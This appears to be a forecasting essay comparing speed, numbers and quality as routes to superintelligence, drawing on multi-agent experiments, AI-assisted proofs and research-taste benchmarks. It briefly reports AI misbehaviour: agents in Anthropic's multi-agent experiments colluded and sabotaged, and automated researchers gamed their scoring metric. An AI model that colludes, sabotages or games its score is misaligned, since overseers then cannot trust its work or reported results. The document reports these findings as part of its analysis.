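| Planning in the game *Minecraft* | −70% to −39% |

Financial analysis divides well among agents, because one can read company filings while another searches the news. But making an item in *Minecraft* takes a few steps that must happen in order. A single agent looked up the recipe, laid out the materials and made the item. In one team, the first agent researched the recipe, the second checked the inventory and the third made the item. Only the third agent's work was necessary, and the team spent much of its budget on messages.

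Teams also tended to do worse on tasks that a single agent already completed more than about 45% of the time. This pattern is only rough, because the statistical model behind it explained about 37% of the variation in performance and the software test used just 20 problems per configuration.

Park and colleagues instead gave every team member the full budget of a lone agent and a shared log for its findings. Five agents with a shared log won as many games as 33 separate ones. In one game, lone agents failed all 64 attempts, but teams of five won 13 of 20. Even if a lone agent's true chance of winning was about 5%, roughly the highest rate consistent with 64 failures, at least one of five separate agents would have won only about a fifth of the time. The extra attempts can't explain the gain, so the agents must have built on each other's discoveries.

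In one packing problem, for example, the agents had to write a program that fits irregular pieces into as small a rectangle as possible. One agent suggested placing each piece where it touches the most other pieces, but its program was slow and barely improved the score. A second agent rebuilt the method from the first one's message and made it work. A third extended the rule to count contact with the walls of the box. Their program filled 94.5% of the space on average, compared with 88.3% for the best of 60 lone agents. The researchers had given the teams and the lone agents the same total working time.

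The two studies reach different conclusions partly because Kim and colleagues made team members share one agent's budget. When Park and colleagues did the same in two of their games, the teams also did worse than a single agent. Their successful teams could also measure whether a partial result was an improvement. On command-line tasks, where the feedback may not show this, two communicating agents did no better than two separate ones. Their largest teams had only five members, so the results are weak evidence of how thousands of agents would perform together.

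Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes one experiment in which 45 agents with a shared forum looked for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. According to 冷眸's Chinese account of the study, *你的AI可能“抱团”骗你？* (2026), the group found 266 flaws, while agents working separately found 21 with about a quarter as many tokens. But about half of the group's flaws were in code that the separate agents had not been assigned to search. In the code that both searched, the group and the separate agents used about the same number of tokens per flaw. The group's main advantage was that it could choose where to look.

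### Can a swarm solve harder problems?

Some people expect large groups of agents to do more than save time. *Artificial symbiotic intelligence* (Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika, 2026) suggests that AGI may arrive as societies of agents whose joint abilities exceed those of any one model. It points out that major transitions in the history of life, from multicellular organisms to human culture, were highly social. The analogy makes the idea plausible but doesn't show how much more a society of agents could do.

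In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence*, Naam (2026) reviews the experimental evidence and finds that extra agents mostly add speed. They can solve many problems sooner, but their gains on harder problems shrink very quickly and may stop. Naam doubts that even billions of copies of today's models would keep making breakthroughs on the hardest problems. He thinks parallel agents are good at searching through many variations of a design but much worse at finding new concepts, which self-sustaining improvement would probably require.

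He also compares the measured gains with those assumed in studies that predict an intelligence explosion. He scales each curve so that the gain from one to ten agents equals one unit, then extends the curves to a billion agents, where the assumed gains are orders of magnitude larger.

The size of that gap depends heavily on how ability grows with the number of agents. Take one unit to be the gain from going from one agent to ten. If every further tenfold increase adds the same amount, a billion agents gain nine units. If ability instead grows as the square root of the number of agents, they gain about 14,600. At 100 agents, the gains are only two units and about four, so experiments with a few dozen agents could easily fail to distinguish the two curves.

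Benchmark scores also understate what a large workforce could do, because they can't exceed 100%, while a growing research workforce can move on to new problems. So a flat benchmark curve is good evidence that extra copies can't solve the remaining problems, but weak evidence that their total research output has stopped growing.

Naam agrees that he has less data than he would like and that agents may get better at working together. He regards newly released data from Anthropic as a natural experiment that could change his mind. Smith, introducing Naam's essay, again questions how much the dispute matters while the underlying models keep improving. Dario Amodei describes a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" whose members are each more capable than a Nobel Prize winner, so limits on swarms of today's models don't show that such a country would be weak.

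### Three large projects

Large teams of agents produced some of the best-known mathematical results of 2026. Two of the projects formalised existing proofs, which means rewriting them so that a computer can check every step.

One was the classification of finite simple groups, whose human proof runs to 15,000 pages, according to Scientific American's *The Enormous Theorem*. In a 2024 discussion in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive*, a participant suggested that AI would suit the job of formalising the proof, which means writing it in Lean, a programming language for computer-checked proofs. The participant thought the arguments were fairly low-level but the proof was hopelessly long for people to formalise. In October 2026 the company Axiom Math announced that dozens of agents, directed by its staff, had formalised it in 24 days.

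Another team of dozens of agents formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* notes that people had expected this to take years. The agents had to prove 29,500 intermediate theorems, or about 2,700 a day, according to DAPLab (2026), a Columbia University laboratory whose members helped build the platform the agents used. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician with a five-year grant to do the same job, said the result shows nothing new about mathematics but a great deal about what formalisation can now do.

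These two projects are good evidence that large teams can finish work much sooner when it divides into thousands of pieces that a computer can check. People had already found the main ideas, so the projects don't show that adding workers can replace insight.

They also required good organisation. In *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, Martin (2026) explains that early attempts at Fermat's Last Theorem failed because the agents lost track of the project. The Prove2Me platform solved this with a shared graph that linked each statement to the smaller statements needed to prove it, so any agent could see which statements were ready to work on.

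Anthropic later repeated the project with 1,000 agents, without Prove2Me or a researcher directing the work. They finished in 28.7 hours, about nine times as fast as the first team. If the "dozens" of agents on the first team were about 50, the new team was 20 times as large, which would put λ at about 0.74.

That figure is unreliable because Anthropic changed much more than the number of agents. The second team had a newer model, different tools and 47 supporting results from the first project. It also wrote a third as many tokens as the first team, so it produced only about three times as much text per hour. The rest of the ninefold gain came from needing less text, which the better model and the earlier results could explain.

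OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem is a harder case for Naam, because the agents produced new mathematics. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents the internal system's proof, along with a version in Lean. TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026) reports that a team of 10,000 agents took 88 hours. If all of them worked throughout, that is 880,000 hours, or about a century of continuous work.

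But we can't tell from this result how much the number of agents mattered, because OpenAI also used an unreleased model. When successes are rare, the chance of getting at least one depends almost entirely on the number of agents multiplied by each agent's chance of success. If the agents had worked separately, 10,000 of them with a one-in-10,000 chance each would have had a 63% chance of at least one success. So would 100 agents running a better model with a 1% chance each. To separate the effect of numbers from the effect of the model, OpenAI would have to run the same model on the same problem with teams of different sizes.

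The agents may also have had outside help. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Says 10,000 AI Agents Solved $1M Maths Problem* (2026) reports that researchers at New York University and Anthropic accused OpenAI of using leaked details of their research. If this is true, the agents contributed less to the solution than their number suggests.

### What copies can do that companies can't

Companies are the closest existing thing to a collective superintelligence, though they still fall well short. AISafety.info, an educational site about AI risk, points out that a company can design every part of a smartphone because the work divides into pieces small enough for one person. But no number of employees could write an operating system in one minute, and ten thousand average physicists would probably have failed to invent general relativity.

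AI copies avoid some of a company's other problems. A new employee may need months of training, whereas a new copy of a trained model starts with all of the model's skills. *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* adds that a company can give any further training to every copy, and that the copies can understand each other's writing.

One reader objected that this works only if separate pieces of training can be combined. Training a model on one task often makes it slightly worse at others, so a company probably couldn't merge a million separately trained specialists into one model with all their skills. The specialists could still share written notes, as people do.

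Large groups of agents also have to limit their communication. A thousand agents form about 500,000 pairs, and each agent can't keep up with the other 999. Kim and colleagues point out that agents also lose information when they compress what they know into messages. Anthropic's thousand-agent team had one leader, 999 helpers and a shared database for claiming tasks and leaving notes. Many companies use a similar arrangement to limit communication.

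Trust between copies isn't automatically well founded, either. Anthropic found that agents work well together when they can treat each other as tools with clear inputs and outputs, but struggle to deal with each other as long-lived peers with their own goals. Its experiments also produced collusion and sabotage. When Anthropic split the relevant information among several agents, even the best groups chose the right option only about 85% of the time, less often than a single agent with all of it. Making the agents more sceptical led them to reject correct objections, while making them more open made them easier to manipulate.

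Copies tend to make the same mistakes, and in this respect they are worse than a varied human staff. If 11 independent judges are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right 92% of the time. If 11 copies are each right 70% of the time but are all wrong about the same questions, their majority is right only 70% of the time. By the formula for correlated forecasting errors, a million copies whose errors have a correlation of 0.3 carry no more information than three or four independent judges.

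A company can make its copies more varied. Park and colleagues told each agent to choose a different approach before starting, and *VerilogMonkey* reports that making a model's output more random improved its results over many attempts. This variety helps only if the model would at least occasionally come up with the right approach.

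## Quality: what better thinking gains

Extra copies and faster chips don't help if a model would never come up with the right approach. It has to think better, which is hard to recognise from outside because an AI that answers difficult exam questions might just be quick or have read a great deal.

The clearest sign of better thinking is a solution to a problem that experts had plenty of time to solve but couldn't. Mathematicians have known about the Riemann hypothesis since 1859, so a lack of time can't explain why they haven't settled it. Another sign is learning more from the same number of experiments, since anyone can learn more by running more of them. Finding mistakes in experts' finished work also counts, at least if the experts had checked it carefully.

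### What an answer key can't show

A test with known answers can show that an AI has caught up with the people who wrote the answers, but not how far it has surpassed them. Todd reports a rise from 40% to 94% on FrontierMath, which is a 23-fold improvement in the odds of a correct answer, but another improvement of that size would add less than six points.

Answer keys also contain mistakes. If 3% of a key is wrong, a perfect model scores 97%, while one that repeats the experts' errors scores 100%.

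Chandra and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *TheoPhysEval*, a set of 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got the right final answer on 49 of them, for under $3 each on average. Several of its answers looked wrong at first, but the errors turned out to be in the human solutions.

Those corrections are some evidence of better thinking. The score is weaker evidence, because a leading expert could do a typical calculation in about a day or less, so it mostly shows that AI can now do this work far more cheaply. The test also doesn't cover choosing what to calculate, which may be the harder part of a physicist's job.

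### Open problems in mathematics

Open problems avoid the limits of an answer key, because a computer can check a proof that no person could have written. The Riemann hypothesis is about the zeros of a certain function, which help mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude. It was 17 million lines of Lean, with no readable paper. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct a day later in a joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after several independently written programs had accepted it.

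The proof relies heavily on earlier human work. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) says in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that on a first look the proof seems to use the full power of modern work on the Langlands program, a web of connections between number theory and the study of symmetry. The proof's basic strategy comes from the mathematician Stepanov's proof of an analogous result in a simpler setting. Stepanov's method counts certain zeros many times over, which is hard to imitate with whole numbers. The new proof does this with long chains of "theta lifts", an existing technique for turning one highly symmetric function into another. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) maps these chains and the other known tools that the proof combines.

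Alpöge chose the starting point, and Claude suggested how long the chains should be. In Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, Konstantin Kakaes writes that this proof seems to have required its human guide's expertise, unlike other recent AI results. According to a summary by Torres (2026) in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, Kakaes also contrasts Alpöge's months of work with OpenAI's October release of 377 results, most of them from a single prompt. The Riemann proof is therefore stronger evidence of what a very good mathematician can do with Claude than of what Claude could have done alone.

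It is also unclear how much of the achievement was insight and how much was search. *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, by the neuroscientist Tony Zador, compared five proofs written in Lean by how many fields of mathematics their steps came from. The Riemann proof covered the equivalent of 12 of 35 fields, the most of the five, and 29% of the links between its steps joined different fields. Zador compares this to Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov by examining far more positions than a person could.

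The comparison is suggestive, but Zador isn't a mathematician and sorted the steps automatically, partly by file name. Only two of the five proofs came from AI, and two of the three human proofs solved much narrower problems. Even if the account is right, a broad search may be a form of better thinking. No single person knows every field well enough to notice when a tool from one would complete an argument in another.

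We may learn more once mathematicians understand the proof. In March, Tao said the problem would probably need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. Zador says mathematicians have so far seen no sign of a new type of mathematics. If the proof contains a surprising new connection, that will count against Naam's doubt that AI can find new concepts. But Kevin Buzzard, quoted in McBurnett's *After the heroes* (2026), said "we don't even know why" the theorem is true.

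#### Finishing what people had started

The year's results on fluids are easier to interpret. The Navier–Stokes and Euler equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow could reach infinite speed in a finite time. In September, Tao (2026) described how Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, with significant help from AI, had shown that it could under the Euler equations if a smooth outside force pushed the fluid. They extended a method by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa that adds small, rapid ripples to a flow and lets the slower motion amplify them. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had come close with similar equations, but their force wasn't quite smooth.

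By November, Alpöge and Buckmaster had removed the outside force for both sets of equations, again using AI heavily. For Navier–Stokes, they built an approximate solution on a computer, then proved that an exact one lies close to it. This was one of the routes experts had expected to work but couldn't carry out, so here AI mainly helped with execution.

*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted two standard assumptions in computer science about how hard certain problems are. One problem is to find three numbers in a list that add up to zero, and the other is to find the shortest route between every pair of points in a network. An internal Anthropic model produced the proof, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams then simplified and strengthened.

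The other result was a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which limits the speedup quantum computers can achieve on problems without special structure. The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026) reports that a start-up's research system, running a non-public Anthropic model, found the proof on the third day of a run. Human experts have since worked through this proof and understood it.

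In October, OpenAI's AI proved that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, a simplified theory of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined. That is half of another Millennium Prize problem. Five outside experts accepted the proof, but Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, said it hadn't properly credited the earlier human work it builds on.

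These results are out of the ordinary even though they use human ideas, because human mathematicians also build on one another's work and the experts had access to the same ideas. The mathematician Tim Gowers, quoted by Quanta Magazine, makes this point about OpenAI's May solution to the unit distance conjecture, a geometry problem. The solution used some highly non-trivial human mathematics, but Gowers wouldn't credit the solution itself to any human.

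Companies announce the problems their models solve but rarely list the ones they fail to solve, so we don't have a full count of failures. P versus NP, perhaps the most important question in computer science, was still open in late November. Without knowing how many problems of each kind the models attempted, we can't calculate a success rate or say how far beyond human mathematicians they are. Todd is probably right to say only that AI has "arguably" gone beyond human-level problem-solving in mathematics.

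AI may also be getting better at finding errors. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a separate 940-page draft proof that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Another expert had been reading it for months. Torres notes that within about eight hours several people had used AI models to find apparent problems in it. Mathematicians were still working through the draft days later, so some of the problems may not be real or may be easy to fix.

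### Choosing experiments

For forecasts of takeoff, better judgement about AI research matters more than better mathematics. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measured one part of this judgement on eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model being tested designs the experiments and interprets the results, while a separate coding agent, the same for every model, runs the experiments. This prevents a model from doing well just because it is good at programming. Each attempt ends after 40 hours on a high-end chip or 120 hours in total, whichever comes first.

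Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two per task, and compared Claude Opus 5.5 with the best human attempt at each task. The model was 2.3 times as efficient, reaching the same scores with about 43% of the experimental computing power. The 95% confidence interval for this ratio runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the true saving in computing power could be as low as 13% or as high as 77%. The model also cost about a thirtieth as much as an average expert's attempt.

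This is better evidence of quality than a test with an answer key, because a model's margin over the experts can keep growing. But each task had an average of three experts, and the best of them may be much weaker than the best researcher at a leading AI company. *TasteVal* also gives each model the research problem, so it doesn't test the ability to pick interesting problems, which is part of Sherburn's definition of research taste.

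Whether progress has accelerated depends on how it is measured. The best models have doubled their efficiency every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before, when measured by experimental computing power saved. They have kept doubling every 14.6 months when measured by final scores. Over a year, the first rate gives a 16-fold gain and the second about 1.8-fold.

A model may reach the expert's score with far less computing power and still finish only slightly ahead, because research on a fixed problem usually brings smaller and smaller gains. The saving in computing power is more relevant to a company that is short of chips, and the final lead is more relevant to whether the model finds things that people would have missed.

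AI has done less well at judging which research is worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to choose the better of two AI safety research proposals and compared their choices with those of experienced researchers. Claude Fable 5, the best model, agreed with the researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, where guessing would give 50%. With so few pairs, a model that guessed would get 60% or more about one time in 30. Human researchers had an estimated agreement of 77%.

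A model with better judgement than the researchers would also lose points whenever it was right and they were wrong, so *TASTE* couldn't recognise superhuman judgement. Still, a model that scores low, agreeing with experts barely more often than chance, probably doesn't have better judgement than they do. In a discussion of *TASTE*, one of its creators doubted that training on one hard-to-check research benchmark would reliably improve performance on others, because models would be much stronger by now if that were easy.

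### Medical diagnosis

In *Building Medical Superintelligence*, Microsoft AI (2026) compared its system MAI-DxO with generalist physicians on simulated cases. Both had to ask questions and order tests before making a diagnosis, which is closer to a doctor's work than picking an answer from a list. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the AI was right 83% of the time and physicians with reference materials 36%. The gap was narrower on more typical emergency cases, at 80% to 47%.

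These cases have known answers, so no one can score above 100%, but the physicians scored far enough below that for the test to show a large advantage over them. The test is weaker evidence about the best possible human performance, because a hospital would normally send a baffling case to a specialist, and several specialists together might do better still. The simulation also left out examining a frightened or confused patient, and it couldn't show whether patients would recover sooner.

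### An uneven profile

These results fit a pattern in which AI is strongest where answers can be checked easily, as with a proof or a program. This is partly because developers can reward a model for correct answers millions of times during training, which they can't do for tasks that are hard to check, such as running a wedding. In *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, Kai Williams (2026) suggests that the ability behind the Riemann proof may not extend far beyond abstract fields like mathematics and coding.

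The unevenness shows even within the Riemann project, where shortening the proof has been easier than explaining it readably. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, the Waterloo mathematician Michael Rubinstein (2026) records that by 25 November people at Anthropic, working with Claude, had cut the Lean proof from about 17 million lines to about 76,000. A computer could confirm that the short version proved the same theorems. Alpöge's attempts at an explanation with Claude ran to more than 250,000 pages. Rubinstein's own 265-page guide, written with three AI systems, still relied on 13 unproved hypotheses in its 22 November draft. That guide was only days old, so the comparison may look different in a few months.

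None of the tests in this section measures how well an AI learns a job over several months, wins a colleague's trust or notices that a client wants something other than what they asked for. AI may be better at these things than its critics think, but the evidence is thin because such work is slow and expensive to grade. Dan Williams notes that responsible sceptics expect superintelligence to be more uneven and less powerful than its proponents do. Evidence from 2026 suggests that the sceptics are right so far about the unevenness. An AI could be far better at mathematics than any human and still not be a TED-AI, which has to match experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

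### Do real problems leave room for better thinking?

Even a much smarter mind would gain little on a problem whose difficulty comes from noise, chaos or missing information. Narayanan and Kapoor made this argument about predicting elections, where chance limits how well anyone can do. Chaos similarly limits weather forecasts. If forecast errors doubled every two days, measuring today's atmosphere 1,000 times more accurately would extend a useful forecast by only about 20 days. A smarter forecaster using the old measurements would gain even less if the existing models were already nearly right.

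Missing information sets a firmer limit on what better thinking can gain. If two diseases give identical results on every available test and one is twice as common as the other, even the best possible doctor will be right only two thirds of the time.

Solving a very hard problem can also have little practical value. Before the fluid results, Tao (2026) wrote that settling the Navier–Stokes question would not radically change how people model the weather or climate, because engineers already know from experience what their simulations can do. Refuting the assumption about sums of three numbers has even less practical value. The new method reduces the number of steps from about *n*² to about *n*<sup>1.9992</sup>. For a list of a million numbers, that saves around 1% of the steps, even ignoring the method's overheads.

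The usual reply compares humans with other animals. A chimpanzee that studied the sky could predict rain slightly better than its neighbours, and it might reasonably conclude that extra intelligence was of little use for forecasting. Humans forecast far better because they invented thermometers, satellites and computers, which gave them information that no chimpanzee could have collected. They also built houses, which made the weather matter less. Similarly, a better doctor who couldn't tell two diseases apart might invent a new test or find a treatment that works for both.

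A limit on how well a task can be done with fixed information isn't a limit on what a smarter mind can achieve. This argument is convincing against the idea that human intelligence is close to the useful maximum, but it is much weaker as evidence that the gains would come quickly. Humans needed thousands of years and very many people to get from watching clouds to launching satellites, and they spent much of that time building and testing things. Some limits also remain at any level of intelligence, such as the inability to predict a fair coin toss.

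### Why quality is the hardest to forecast

Forecasters can measure an AI's tokens per second and count the copies a company runs, but quality has no comparable unit. *TasteVal* comes closest to offering one, and it reports two very different trends for the same models.

Open problems don't provide a trend line either, because a problem stays unsolved until someone solves it. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic asked an unreleased Claude model to resolve the Riemann hypothesis. Anthropic reported that the model failed but produced a new result on a related question. Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem* says the result raised a known lower bound from 41.6% to 67.2%, and quotes the company saying it didn't expect the same techniques to lead to a proof. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* said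 the problem was no closer to being solved than a week earlier. Alpöge and Claude proved the hypothesis a little over three months later.

Steady improvement can produce sudden results like this. Suppose a problem requires five separate ideas, and nobody can tell whether any of them is useful until all five are in place. A model that finds each idea 10% of the time will find all five in one attempt out of 100,000, so 1,000 attempts give it about a 1% chance of success. A model that finds each idea five times as often, or 50% of the time, will succeed in one attempt out of 32, so 1,000 attempts will almost certainly be enough.

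Forecasters could predict such a jump if they knew how many ideas a problem needed and how often a model would find each one. They know neither for an unsolved problem, so they can't tell whether the next model will solve a problem that looks untouched or whether it needs an idea that none of the next several models will have.

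## Weighing speed, numbers and quality against each other

Bostrom distinguishes a superintelligence's direct reach, which is what it can do itself, from its indirect reach, which includes what it could do after building something more capable. In his chapter *Forms of Superintelligence*, he argues that the speed, collective and quality forms have equal indirect reach because each could eventually develop the technology to create the other two.

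That claim is weak because, by the same reasoning, present-day humanity has equal indirect reach, provided people can eventually build some form of superintelligence. Bostrom accepts this, but adds that any of the three forms could create the others sooner than people could create one.

### Where equal indirect reach could fail

"Eventually" could be a long time. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of doubling a robot factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers with today's tools could do it in ten minutes, because they would need several rounds of finding, making and testing improvements. Better tools would let more engineers work at once, but developing those tools also takes research and time. A collective superintelligence trying to build a smarter mind could face the same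 delay.

Building another form also takes chips. A collective that already uses every chip it has would have to shut down some of its members to train a smarter successor.

Communication delays limit how far speed and numbers can be combined. Light takes about 0.07 seconds to travel halfway round the world, which would feel like more than 18 hours to a mind running a million times faster than a human. Bostrom therefore expects very fast minds that work together to be housed in the same building, which limits the size of their team.

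The argument also assumes that a mind can build a smarter one without already being smarter. A million copies of an ordinary mind might never find the design if it depends on an idea that ordinary minds would never have. Evolution gives us good reason to doubt that the design needs such an idea, since it produced human intelligence without understanding anything. AI companies also make progress partly by trying changes and keeping whatever works. But blind search can be extremely slow and use a lot of resources, so the forms could have equal indirect reach in principle but very unequal reach within any given decade.

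Bostrom is more cautious about direct reach, where he thinks there may be no definite order, since a slightly smarter mind might achieve less than an enormously faster one. If he had to choose, he would call quality the most capable form "in some vague sense", because it could solve problems that are practically out of reach for the other two. For example, he doubts that an office building full of hack writers could have produced the equal of *In Search of Lost Time*, which Proust wrote alone.

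### One computing budget

An AI company can't maximise all three at once, because each uses chips. Suppose it can run 10,000 copies of a model at human speed. For the same money, it could run 1,000 copies ten times as fast, or 1,000 copies of a smarter model that costs ten times as much to run. Let the team's output be

*N*^λ × *s* × *q*,

where *N* is the number of copies, *s* is how much faster they finish a project, and *q* is how much more each copy achieves in the same time because it is smarter. The table uses λ = 0.5. In the last column, people would spend half of each project waiting for experiments, so by Amdahl's law the fast copies finish only 1.8 times as fast.

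| Team | Copies | Thinking speed | Output with no waiting | Output with half the time spent waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 10,000 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| Fast | 1,000 | 10 | 316 | 57 |
| Smart | 1,000 | 1 | 32 × *q* | 32 × *q* |

The fast team produces three times as much as the large one when nobody has to wait, but little more than half as much when waiting takes up half the time. The two teams produce the same amount when waiting takes up about 24% of the time.

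Experts' guesses about AI research fall on both sides of that figure. In Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, AI researchers imagined a company with plenty of AI staff who worked 30 times as fast as people. They guessed that progress would be only 2 to 20 times as fast, because experiments would still take time to run. If waiting for experiments were the only obstacle, those guesses would imply that it takes up about 2% to 48% of the work.

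The smart team beats the large team if each copy achieves more than about 3.2 times as much, and it beats the fast team, when there is no waiting, if each copy achieves more than ten times as much. In general, a model that costs *k* times as much to run has to be more than *k*^λ times as productive to beat more copies of the cheaper one. This threshold is lower when extra copies add less. At λ = 0.3, a model that is ten times as expensive only has to be twice as productive.

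Current prices allow a rough comparison. At Anthropic's list prices, Claude Fable 5.2 costs twice as much per input token as Claude Opus 5.5, so by this formula it has to achieve about 1.4 times as much to justify its price. On the Remote Labor Index, a test based on freelance projects, Anthropic reports 41.3% for Fable and 21.3% for Opus, a ratio of 1.9. On the coding test FrontierCode 2.0, the scores are 49.1% and 45.5%, a ratio of less than 1.1. The smarter model therefore seems worth the extra money for the freelance projects but not for the coding, although the models may use different numbers of tokens per task.

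#### What the example assumes

The example assumes that running a copy ten times as fast needs ten times as many chips. Greenblatt and Lifland made a similar assumption for AutomatedCorp, but real prices can be worse. When Anthropic introduced a fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6, it charged six times as much per token for 2.5 times the speed, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed*. A fast copy running nonstop therefore cost as much as 15 normal ones. On the example's budget, the company could afford only 667 fast copies. Even with no waiting, their output would be about 65, clearly worse than the large team's. At the lower price Anthropic now charges for Fable's fast mode, the company could afford 2,000 fast copies, with an output of about 112, slightly better than the large team's.

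It also assumes that chips sit idle while a copy waits, but a company could give them to other copies. If human-speed copies spent half their time waiting, the company could run about 20,000 of them, for an output of 141, or 11,000 fast copies, for an output of 191. The fast team would again produce more. But either team would have about 10,000 experiments running at any moment, and the example doesn't count the chips those need. If the company can't run that many experiments, the fast copies would spend most of their time waiting to run one. A smarter model would still help if it learned more from each experiment.

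Finally, the example uses the same λ for teams of any size, so every extra copy adds something. Trammell thinks this is implausible, because the tools available at any moment can coordinate only so many researchers. If the limit is 2,000 copies, the large team's output falls from 100 to 45, which is less than the 57 the fast team produces even when it spends half its time waiting.

### Ten days in one, or a team of ten

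A researcher who lives through ten days for every calendar day does as many hours of work as a team of ten working at normal speed. When Cotra describes a tenfold labour uplift, she warns readers to picture the fast researcher rather than the team, because the team would achieve much less.

The fast researcher can use each day's results to plan the next day's work, and can do this nine times before the outside day ends. Ten people have to divide up the problem before any of them has seen the first day's results. They also have to explain to each other things that one person would remember. At λ = 0.5, the team achieves about 3.2 times as much as one person, and matching the fast researcher would take 100 people. At λ = 0.2, it would take 100,000.

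The difference matters when people report how much AI helps them. Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research, distinguishes serial labour acceleration, where AI is as useful as making every employee faster, from parallel labour acceleration, where it is as useful as hiring more people like them. An employee who says that AI makes them "four times as productive" could mean either. Greenblatt estimates that a fourfold serial acceleration would make overall AI progress about 1.75 times as fast. If we put λ = 0.5 into his calculation, a fourfold parallel acceleration would make it only about 1.3 times as fast.

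One possible advantage of a team is that its members can think differently from one another. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr, because all hundred would have had the same biases. A single Einstein thinking a hundred times faster would have had them too. Trammell expects that AI teams could eventually be more varied than human ones, since developers can alter a neural network far more easily than a brain.

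Bostrom is optimistic about numbers if they are large enough. He imagines MegaEarth, a planet with today's technology and a million times as many people. If one person in ten billion is a Newton or an Einstein, MegaEarth would have 700,000 of them alive at once, and he thinks its science would advance very quickly.

A participant in *Superintelligence 5* objected that history doesn't look like this. They estimated that significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, while the number of scientists probably grew about as much, leaving total progress roughly constant. They blamed the scientific community's limited ability to notice and absorb good work.

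Others in the discussion thought earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries. One who had worked on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, said that each experiment there was much harder than the last. In the standard model, the first explanation means that λ is very low and the second means that β is high. It is hard to separate the two using the historical record, because the number of scientists and the difficulty of the remaining problems grew together. On MegaEarth, most of the 700,000 geniuses would be wasted if good work goes unnoticed, but if discoveries are getting harder, the geniuses would still make progress much faster than one of them could.

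### Which form suits which task

Since no form wins everywhere, it is more useful to ask what a particular task needs.

| Feature of the task | Form that helps most | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Long chain of dependent steps | Speed | No copy can start a step before the previous one is finished |
| Divides into separate parts | Numbers | Copies can do the parts at the same time |
| Answers are easy to check | Numbers | Only one of many attempts has to succeed |
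| Long physical waits | Quality | Better experiments mean fewer waits |
| Needs a new idea | Quality | More time or copies don't help if the model would never think of it |

If the physical waits don't depend on one another, however, numbers can help more than quality, because many copies can run their experiments side by side. A task can also have several of these features. Bostrom thinks the problems most likely to need quality are those whose parts all affect one another, whose steps nobody can check separately, and which call for new concepts. He suggests that some art, strategy and scientific breakthroughs, and perhaps philosophy, are like this.

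When results are easy to check, the difficulty can also shift to designing the measure. Anthropic ran nine automated researchers in parallel, each starting in a different direction, on an AI safety problem where a computer could score the results. It concluded that automated research on problems that can be scored this way is already practical. But the researchers sometimes gamed the score in ways Anthropic hadn't anticipated, and extra copies would only find the flaws in a bad measure sooner. Anthropic now considers designing good measures the main bottleneck.

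The most useful form can therefore change during a project. When people wrote all the code, a company short of programmers could gain a lot from more copies of an AI. Once code is easy to produce, the same company may be waiting for experiments or for someone to think of a better one, and another thousand copies would add little.

### What forecasting measures miss

Benchmarks mostly measure quality, at least until a model reaches the top of the scale. But developers can raise a score by letting a model think for longer or make many attempts. Part of a gain may therefore come from extra computing, and a score reported without time and cost doesn't show how much.

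The time horizon also leaves out speed and numbers. It measures tasks by how long they take humans, so a model that does a 12-hour task in ten minutes can have the same horizon as one that takes a week. The horizon stays the same whether a company runs ten copies of a model or ten million. It does show whether a model can finish a long piece of work without failing, which matters a great deal for automation.

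An unchanged horizon could therefore hide a large increase in what AI can do. If new chips made a model ten times as fast at the same cost, its horizon wouldn't change, but the large team's output in the example above would rise from 100 to 1,000, assuming no waiting. A longer horizon could also overstate the increase if the model is too slow or too expensive to run in large numbers.

Revenue partly reflects all three, because customers pay for better answers, faster answers and more of them. But it doesn't distinguish between them, and it excludes the work AI companies' models do in-house. Price cuts also hide growth in numbers. Anthropic charges $8 per million input tokens for Fable 5.2, down from $10 for Fable 5.1, so the same revenue now represents 25% more input tokens.

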